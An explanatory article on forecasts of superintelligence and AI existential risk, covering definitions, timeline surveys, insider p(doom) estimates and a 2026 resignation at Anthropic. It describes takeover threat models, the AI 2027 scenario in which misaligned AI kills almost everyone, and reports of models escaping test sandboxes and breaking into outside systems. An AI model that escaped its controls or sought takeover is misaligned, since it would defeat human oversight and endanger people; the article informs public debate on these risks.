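# Whether AI will pose an existential threat within about a decade, and how forecasts of superintelligence are received

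## What exactly is being forecast?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies, researchers and forecasters now warn publicly that AI systems far more capable than any person may exist within a few years, and that such systems could end human control of the world, or human life. The warning combines a claim about when AI will reach a stated level of ability, a date forecasters call a timeline, with a claim about what would happen to humanity once it did. The credibility of the people giving the warning settles neither claim, since someone with a product to sell can still be right about a date. Speakers also use the same few words for quite different events.

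### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. There is no agreed test for it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, refers in its charter to systems that outdo humans at "most economically valuable work". The blogger Scott Alexander sets the threshold at 90% of knowledge-work jobs (*My AI Opinions*, Astral Codex Ten). The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, prefers a stricter standard, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes TED-AI as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

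The choice of definition can move a forecast date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organization RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, a gap of 69 years between two events that sound similar.

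Superintelligence would be more capable than AGI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the word to any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains". The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a similar working definition but compares AI with the best humans. Under both definitions, a program that beats every chess champion but can do nothing else does not qualify. Alexander also uses a much more demanding test, an AI that could produce a century's worth of technological progress in one year if it had its own laboratories and factories. He gives an even chance that such a system would follow AGI within ten years, and a 25% chance that it would take more than fifty.

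Many short timelines, meaning forecasts of superintelligence within about ten years, rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Current models already help by writing code and generating training data, as Sarma and colleagues note. In the strong sense, though, recursive self-improvement means that AI does all or nearly all of the work. An intelligence explosion is the very fast growth in ability that might follow.

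AI that improves AI need not cause an intelligence explosion. For illustration, if the first doubling of AI's ability took a year and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would in theory fit into two years, and only physical limits would stop growth. If each doubling instead took longer than the last, because chips ran short or good ideas got harder to find, AI would keep improving AI without an explosion. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, counts this among the biggest gaps in his own thinking. He doubts that anyone knows how progress behaves once there is far more AI talent than computing power for it to use.

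Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and a system that pursues something else is misaligned. Many of the warnings stem from the fear that misaligned AI would cause an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot win back. People might or might not survive a takeover. An existential threat is a danger of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so a permanent dictatorship would count even if nobody died.

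In his Astral Codex Ten estimates, Alexander considers existential catastrophe more than twice as likely as extinction. He gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they do not, he sees a 30% chance that the future goes permanently wrong in some other way, for instance through partly misaligned AI, an abhorrent regime or a nuclear war. That adds 24 percentage points (30% of the remaining 80%), for a total of about 44%.

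### Five events with five dates

"How long have we got?" has no answer until someone adds "until what?" Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a survey of forecasts in his AI newsletter, separates several events that conversation tends to merge. Five of them matter most here:

1. A system with the stated ability exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it.
2. AI systems take over AI research, and human researchers drop out of the loop.
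3. Humans lose the ability to change how things turn out, which forecasters call the point of no return.
4. AI systems visibly rule.
5. People die, many of them or all of them.

The AI Futures Project uses a milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) for the automation of research. Lifland and colleagues place it roughly where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Reaching this milestone would not imply that anyone had lost control. A takeover could also become impossible to prevent while ordinary life carried on as before.

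Daniel Kokotajlo made that argument in 2020 in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, giving three examples. In the first, a company has a superhuman system still safely confined, but nobody knows how to align it, competitors will soon build their own, and there is no time to convince them of the risk. In the second, weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that slowing them down has become politically impossible. In the third, AI persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that governments can no longer take the problem seriously, so the point of no return arrives before AGI does. Kokotajlo concluded that people should plan around the last date on which they can still act.

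Forecasting the point of no return makes sense for planning, but the forecast is hard to check. A company can announce a new model, and everyone would notice robots running a government, whereas nobody may be able to tell that the last chance to intervene has passed. Mowshowitz accepts that the point of no return and the start of recursive self-improvement are probably not single moments, though he still finds both terms useful for describing a period of time.

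Economic change has a separate timeline. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability exists, when it is deployed in products, and when it measurably affects society. In their example, a researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right, because a system could work in a laboratory in 2030 and businesses and regulators could then need fifteen years to absorb it. Electricity took longer, with productivity across American manufacturing rising two to four decades after factories first adopted it. AI may well spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

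AI could still become dangerous quickly even if it changes the economy slowly. Alexander's median estimate on Astral Codex Ten is that AGI will take ten years to go from being able to do most knowledge work to actually doing half of it, but that AI will take only four years to go from AGI to outclassing the top human geniuses in most fields. So in most of the futures he considers, superhuman AI exists before human-level AI has finished spreading through offices.

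### How to read a date

Even when two people are forecasting the same event, the year each gives may be a median or a mode. The median is the date by which a forecaster gives the event an even chance of having happened. The mode is the single most likely year. If someone gives 20% to 2028, 15% to 2029, and 10% each to 2030 and 2031, then spreads the other 45% thinly over later decades and the possibility that it never happens, the mode is 2028 but the median is 2031, when the running total passes 50%. AI forecasts tend to have this lopsided shape because the event cannot happen earlier than today but could happen very late.

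Newspapers have confused forecasters' most likely year with their median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027, which was their most likely year, though their medians were later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in January 2026, objected that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others had compared that year with newer figures based on medians and reported the gap as a change of mind. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had in fact moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, but the comparison exaggerated the change.

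A median also leaves out the spread of a forecast. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander puts the chance of AGI at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Quoting only "2034" omits both the 25% chance he gives to AGI by 2027 and the 25% he leaves for after 2045.

Many forecasts also depend on a condition that people leave out when they repeat them. Lifland and colleagues expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. To turn this into an unconditional forecast, a reader has to estimate the probability of a slowdown. In an invented example, the milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by some date without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%. Two people who agree about everything could therefore give different numbers, 60% and 45%, because only the first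 assumes no slowdown.

One kind of forecast does not always convert mechanically into the other. Alexander had long put his "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's probability of catastrophe from AI, at 20%. He later estimated a 40% chance that the United States and China would agree to a well-designed pause in time. Multiplying his 20% by the 60% chance of no such pause would give 12%. He kept it near 20%, partly because he thinks a pause would mostly postpone the danger, and partly because pauses seem likelier to him in worlds that were already safer.

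### What a percentage means here

A probability that superintelligence will cause human extinction expresses how strongly a person believes it will happen, since there are no past cases to count. An insurer who gives a house a 1% chance of burning down, by contrast, relies on records of many houses. The extinction probability can be read as the odds at which that person would consider a bet fair, ignoring the fact that nobody would be alive to collect if extinction occurred.

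Such numbers must be consistent with one another (extinction through takeover cannot be likelier than takeover), and they should change when evidence arrives. Weather forecasts can also be checked against outcomes, by seeing whether it rains on about a tenth of the days given a 10% chance. Humanity's survival would not refute a 10% forecast of extinction, because that forecast gives survival a 90% chance. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts that could be checked as weather forecasts are among the field's main weaknesses. They also find that clearer definitions would not end the dispute, because people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

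A forecast of extinction needs a period as well as a percentage. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. If we assume for illustration that the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over the decade means an annual risk p for which (1 − p)^10 = 0.9, or about 1.05%. This is slightly more than 1% because each year's risk applies only if humanity survived the earlier years. A steady 5% a year would come to about 40% over the decade.

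Few people who give such warnings think the risk is constant from year to year. If it were zero for the first five years and equal in each of the next five, the same 10% would mean about 2.1% in each of the later years. Getting through the first five years without a catastrophe would then be very little evidence against the forecast.

### Where the disagreement sits

A ten-year forecast of extinction from AI is easier to debate as the product of three probabilities: that superintelligence arrives within the decade, that it leads to a takeover if it arrives, and that a takeover leads to extinction. The rows below are illustrative and aren't anyone's actual forecast.

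| | Superintelligence within the decade | Takeover, if it arrives | Extinction, if there is a takeover | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | about 32% |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 9% |
| Low | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4% |

The calculation leaves out some routes to disaster, such as people using AI to build a biological weapon, and it includes deaths that come after the decade ends. It does show how moderate differences compound. No entry in the high row is more than five times its counterpart in the low row, yet the results differ by a factor of almost 80.

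People who expect progress to stall, or who see AI as an ordinary technology, dispute the chance that superintelligence arrives so soon, not the other two numbers. Expecting superintelligence soon also doesn't commit anyone to expecting catastrophe. In the low row, raising the chance of arrival from 0.2 to 1 still gives a result of only 2%.

Others accept the early date and argue about takeover. Lifland and colleagues hold that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, is more hopeful, partly because today's language models have turned out friendlier than he would have guessed. He gives a 20% chance that AI will want humanity gone, assuming the current level of safety work, but would raise it to 50% if companies did only what ordinary commercial incentives encourage. An early superintelligence also leaves less time for alignment research,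 so a person may reasonably think takeover is more likely if superintelligence arrives in 2028 than if it arrives in 2036.

People who are otherwise close allies disagree about the chance of extinction after a takeover. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, argues that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill a large fraction of humanity but probably not everyone. He calls the topic very speculative, and he doubts that changing the chance of extinction from 90% to 10% should change what most people do about the problem. Anyone who already counts a permanent loss of control as an existential catastrophe can ignore the extinction column, and the three rows then come to 45%, 18% and 2%.

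## Who says superintelligence is near, and how did the claim spread?

The idea that machines might outthink people and then improve themselves dates to about 1965. That year the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, Good reasoned that this machine could design better ones and set off what he called an "intelligence explosion". He expected it to be the last invention people would need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

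In another well-known forecast, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Forecasts for around 2030 are therefore older than the language models that people now cite to support them.

Through the 1990s and 2000s the subject mostly interested futurists, science-fiction readers and a small community on internet forums. One of its central members, the self-taught researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave the argument academic form in 2014 and became a bestseller. Bostrom dealt mainly with whether people could control a superintelligence and did not commit to a date. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter that August and added that AI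 might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its Statement on AI Risk on May 30, 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. The one-sentence statement, which MIRI's *The Problem* reproduces, says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it, as did the heads of the three leading developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement gives no date or probability, so people who disagreed about both could sign it.

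### The developers' dates

From 2024 the heads of AI companies began to give dates for their predictions, though rarely for the same event. Altman talks about superintelligence and Hassabis about AGI, meaning a system with all the cognitive abilities people have. Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, usually talks about AI that is smarter than any single person. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which he has defined as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies.

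| Speaker | Milestone | Earlier statement | Later statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Superintelligence | September 2024: possible in "a few thousand days" | February 2026: early versions may be a couple of years away |
| Dario Amodei | Powerful AI | October 2024: could come as early as 2026, or take much longer | Mid-2026: likely if current trends last a year or two longer |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI | April 2025: in five to ten years | January 2026: 50% chance by the end of the decade |
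| Elon Musk | AI smarter than any one person | March 2024: probably in 2025 | January 2026: by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |

Altman's date for superintelligence has moved closer. In his 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, he wrote that it might arrive in "a few thousand days", though it could take longer. Three thousand days from the essay is December 2032, and five thousand is mid-2038. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he suggested that by the end of 2028 data centers might hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than human brains do. In October 2025 he had also announced a company target, rather than a forecast, of having a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, and said OpenAI might miss it.

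Musk expected AI to surpass any single person in 2025, then predicted a later year once 2025 had passed. He also moved his date for AI that is smarter than all of humanity combined from 2029 to 2030 or 2031. Hassabis has stayed close to 2030, and he is the only one of the four whose later statement includes a probability.

Amodei's statements are harder to compare, because he has changed both the milestone and the degree of confidence. In October 2024 he named 2026 as the earliest plausible year for powerful AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote that the point at which one generation of AI builds the next without human help "may be only 1–2 years away", in a passage that Glenn Lockwood copied into his online notes. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he returned to powerful AI, which he considers likely if scaling laws hold for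 another year or two. Scaling laws are the observed regularity by which AI becomes more capable as developers use more computing power. So an earliest date of 2026 had become a likely date of roughly 2027 or 2028. The two are consistent, but someone who remembers only the years will think that he has postponed the event.

The January essay reached a general audience partly through the news site Axios, which received it in advance. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) led with an imminent "real danger" of civilization-scale damage. In the essay's opening pages, Amodei also urged readers to avoid "doomerism", his word for treating AI risk in a quasi-religious way, and said he believed deeply that humanity could come through.

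### A scenario and a book

Two publications in 2025 brought the argument to people who did not follow AI companies. The first was *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors released on April 3. It is a footnoted story, told month by month, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research while the United States and China race each other. The reader then chooses between two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing, and its misaligned AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon around 2030. In the other, the company slows down, and its researchers build systems that people can oversee.

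The *New York Times* ran a column about the scenario on the day it appeared. In May, *Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for his podcast, and Vice President JD Vance told Douthat that he had read the scenario. In July, the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours released a video version on YouTube that drew millions of views. The scenario's title fixed a single year in the public mind.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, came out on September 16, 2025 and made the *New York Times* bestseller list. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, humanity will go extinct, and they call for an international ban. They do not say when this would happen. They think the outcome is much easier to predict than the date, just as one can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing where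 each molecule will go.

MIRI says its researchers would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within the next year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. That range is much wider than the title *AI 2027* suggests. A reader could accept the whole book without accepting any of the scenario's dates.

### Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data, and he said he was leaving the industry. Coxon described three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Nearly all of that was at OpenAI, where he worked from July 2023 until he moved to Anthropic in July 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human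 extinction* (2026).

Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. According to him, executives and senior researchers chose mild words for the press but expressed their fear in private, which he took as evidence that the fear was not a marketing stunt.

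Coxon, who had worked at both companies, wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake for civilization, whereas people at Anthropic understood it well but felt they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He complained that the safety work at both companies could not withstand the competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also objected to private companies making this decision alone, and suggested that preventing a catastrophe might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

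Coxon feared future systems, but he told CBS News in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill* (2026) that AI was safe for people to use today. An incident in July had helped push him to speak, Hall (2026) reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, citing an interview Coxon gave to *Wired*. OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test had got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Coxon stressed that the problem was broader than that one breach.

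### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly less than 90 minutes after Coxon's thread began. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put his own estimate of the chance of this happening within the next decade at above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one.

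Hubinger called the risk from current models low. TechSpot reports that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. So if people can use an AI system safely in 2026, that doesn't contradict anything he said.

Coxon and Hubinger used different deadlines, which is easy to miss because of the word "correct". Coxon's deadline, the end of the decade, was a little over three years away if that means 2029 and a little over four if it means 2030. Hubinger's ten years run to September 2036. Hubinger gave no probability for the shorter period, and Coxon gave none at all, saying only that developers believed extinction "could" happen. Some retellings merged the two claims. The software blogger paddo (2026), for example, quoted Hubinger accurately in the body of *I Agree With Jacob* but summarized him at the top as putting extinction above 10% "this decade".

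Other employees made similar claims. In a post that Cal Newport quotes, Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen "in the next few years" and that concern generally rose with seniority. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected nine such statements within three days. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said that Coxon's view was common among her peers and that no viable scientific plan yet existed for the risks of self-improving AI. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, confirmed that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know his own probability of literal extinction, but thought humanity would need luck to avoid all the ways AI could go badly at the present pace.

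These replies are good evidence for Coxon's claim that people inside the companies hold this belief. Current employees, some of them in senior safety posts, said so under their own names. The replies don't show how common the belief is among staff, because people who thought Coxon was wrong had less reason to reply and more reason to avoid a public quarrel. They also don't show how large the danger is, however many employees believe in it.

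### The reach of the posts

Coxon's posts had reached over 100 million people by the next morning, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). But X counts views, not people, and one person can account for several views. His first post had 169 million views by September 13. Hubinger's reply had 40.2 million by September 10, according to Zeteo.

Earlier resignations with much the same message drew far fewer views. The blogger Paddo reports 6 million for Jan Leike's announcement, which said that safety at OpenAI had lost out to "shiny products" when he left in May 2024, and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026. Paddo attributes the difference to the replies, arguing that one person's claim became a disclosure once the head of alignment science confirmed it and gave a number.

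That probably explains part of it, but Coxon also spoke after a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic had each admitted that their models had broken out of test environments and into real systems, and shortly before Anthropic's planned public share sale. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before the thread went up, and three accounts devoted to AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. Paddo sees this as an ordinary press embargo, which seems right, but it does mean that the thread had an organized launch and did not depend on chance readers.

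Within three days the story had spread beyond the technology press. Coxon appeared on CNN with Anderson Cooper on September 9, and the same day Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI. By September 11 the celebrity news site TMZ had published *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026).

For many readers this was a first encounter with p(doom), but *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) pointed out that the figures were old. Hinton had earlier estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes extinction, Musk had put the risk as high as 20%, and Amodei had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". None of these figures is a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, and Amodei's covers more than extinction. Axios thought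 the figures shocked readers because people in AI laboratories use such numbers differently from the public. A passenger who heard 10% from an aircraft maker's head of safety would get off the plane, but people in a laboratory can use the same figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent.

### What the companies said

The companies said little at first. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered the Associated Press, and neither responded to Hall at *Scientific American*. Paddo reports that Anthropic told CBS it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and that OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets. But around the same time, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" in a blog post. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) quotes him asking governments to make international coordination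 on AI a top priority.

Anthropic's fullest answer came from its chief executive, Amodei. According to paddo, he told CNN on September 13 that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published the day before, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer and that developers must improve their models more slowly. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favorably. Amodei did not endorse the temporary ban Coxon had suggested, and his version of pacing would let training continue.

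Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objected to the way people had come to talk about AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. The objection is fair, and it applies to his own 25% estimate. But a probability can still summarize what someone expects developers and governments to do, and most of the people quoted above seem to use it that way.

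### Christiano's one-year figures

In November, Paul Christiano gave the nearest dates of any prominent insider. He led alignment at OpenAI, where he helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, and later ran AI safety for the US government's AI Safety Institute. He now heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. On September 9, the day after Coxon's resignation, he joined the board and safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

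In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview published on November 16, Patel (2026) asked Christiano how likely an AI takeover was in the next 6 to 12 months. Christiano put it at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He thought the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers went full speed ahead, without precautions that would significantly slow them down. He also saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if the industry continued on its current trajectory without slowing. By superintelligence he meant systems much better than people at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of controlling or competing with.

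Christiano said he was speaking as a private citizen, so neither figure is a position of OpenAI or its board. The 10% is a rough order of magnitude, as his comparison with 1% shows, and unlike the one-in-three figure, it allows for some chance that developers slow down. For an industry at full speed, he put the risk of a takeover within the year above 10% and the chance of superintelligence at one in three. If such a takeover would require superintelligence, these estimates imply that a superintelligent system would take over more than 30% of the time, though Christiano did not state that number himself.

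Christiano and Hubinger both gave a figure of 10%, but for different outcomes and periods. Hubinger was estimating the chance that everyone would die within ten years, while Christiano was estimating the chance of a loss of control within one year, which some or most people might survive. According to Axios, Christiano wrote when he joined the board that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die" as a result.

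Christiano is more worried over a longer period. A week before the podcast, he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and called a takeover a high risk within three years (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He had changed his mind partly because OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take months, possibly as long as a year. He conceded that few people share this view, but thought a pause reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic came to agree with it.

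## What do forecasters expect, and how good is their record?

Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is far higher than is typical. Most AI researchers and experienced forecasters who have answered structured surveys expect even AGI to take decades, although one group that extrapolates from current trends expects AI to take over AI research in 2027. Nobody can grade these forecasts yet, because AGI has not arrived. But many of the same people also made narrower predictions about AI whose dates have passed, and the researchers and forecasting panels mostly underestimated AI progress.

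### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the longest series of surveys of the field. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, according to its *FAQ* on its methods. The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, without human help. The 2,778 researchers who took part in 2023 put the chance of such machines at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, assuming that science continued without serious disruption. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date was 2060.

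The year 2047 was calculated from researchers' answers, and it is possible that none of them wrote it down. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts arrive at such a date. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The analysts use their judgment in deciding how to fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. They then look for the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%.

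Sarma and colleagues also report that rephrasing the question without changing the definition can move the date by 10 to 15 years. The much later date for the full automation of labor, 2116, is odd. If machines could do every task more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every job. AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so no respondent had to reconcile the two answers. The gap suggests that many researchers had no settled date in mind.

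The date hardly moved for years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 gave an even chance by 2058, and a new group in 2019 said 2060. Some of the 2016 respondents answered again in 2019, and their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076. The drop from 2060 to 2047 came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two. AI Impacts presents the 2024 survey, now two years old, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought".

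In 2023, 1,321 researchers also estimated for AI Impacts the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. The question had no deadline, so the 5% can't be compared with Hubinger's figure for the next ten years. Depending on how the question was worded, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction (cited in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?*, 2025). Yet 68% of researchers in the same survey thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

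Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 replied. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a reader called lilly argued that researchers who do not worry about AI may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which helps, but it could not compare the opinions of people who did and didn't reply. Self-selection can have a large effect. When the organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question as the survey, before anyone had spoken, the mean answer was 50.5%. AI Impacts at least invited people based on their publications, not their interest in the subject.

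Researchers' policy views are separate from their timeline forecasts. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, published in November, Sandle (2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

### Panels, prediction websites and trend models

Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting it. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, therefore questions AI experts alongside superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answers new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the vast majority of the panel's early forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies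 predicted.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the AGI forecasts the panel made in April and May 2026. The forecasts used a strict definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and running it may cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If so, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, while superforecasters expected it in 2047.

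The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Accounting for that, someone with the median expert's views would give AGI about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%) and a 20% chance by 2039. The chance of AGI within ten years would be lower than 20%, and the chance of superintelligence in that time would be lower still.

The panel does expect large changes, however, and its expectations have grown. In mid-2025, 38% of the experts thought AI's impact by 2040 would most likely resemble that of a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Nine months later, 53% of the same experts thought so. On average, experts also gave a 24% chance of an impact comparable to that of agriculture and an 11% chance of one comparable to the rise of humans.

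Prediction websites give earlier dates. On Metaculus, where anyone can submit a forecast and the site scores it, the median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. Part of the difference arises because a website needs a test that somebody can check, and an AI system can pass a specific test before it can do everything people do. Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus has a good record on short-term questions, but its users may be unusually keen on technology. On sites where people bet money, few want to tie up their stake for decades, so a wealthy trader could easily move the price.

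Quantitative models start from measured trends instead of opinions. The best known early example is *Biological Anchors*, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the funder Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain and projected when a developer could afford that much. Her median date was about 2050. Later analysts put newer figures for hardware and algorithms into models of this kind and got a central date of around 2030. The result depends heavily on the estimate used for the brain's computation, and such estimates differ by several powers of ten.

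| Forecast | Event | Year with an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| LEAP, experts, spring 2026 | AGI, strict definition with a cost limit | 2050, if it happens this century |
| LEAP, superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens this century |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI, by an easier test than most definitions | About 2033 |
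| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The last row refers to a narrower event than the others, because a system could take over AI research before it could do every other job. That explains only part of the gap, because the AI Futures Project expects a system that can do all white-collar work to follow soon afterward, and LEAP's median expert does not.

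### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project's path to superintelligence starts with an Automated Coder, which is good enough that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The next stage is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can also decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, a skill the forecasters call research taste. The last two stages are TED-AI, which outperforms top experts at virtually everything, and then superintelligence.

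The project's model measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If a new training method achieves the same result with half the computing power, effective compute doubles with the same chips. A company can increase it by buying more chips or doing research that improves its software. How fast the research goes depends on how much code the company can write, how much computing power it has for experiments, and how good its research taste is.

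As effective compute grows, AI can write more of the research code and later choose more of the experiments, so the software improves faster and effective compute grows faster still. But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and experiments still need chips however quickly AI can write the code for them. In August 2026 the forecasters added another delay to the model, because a better algorithm has no effect until the company has trained a new system with it. This made very sudden jumps less likely in their simulations.

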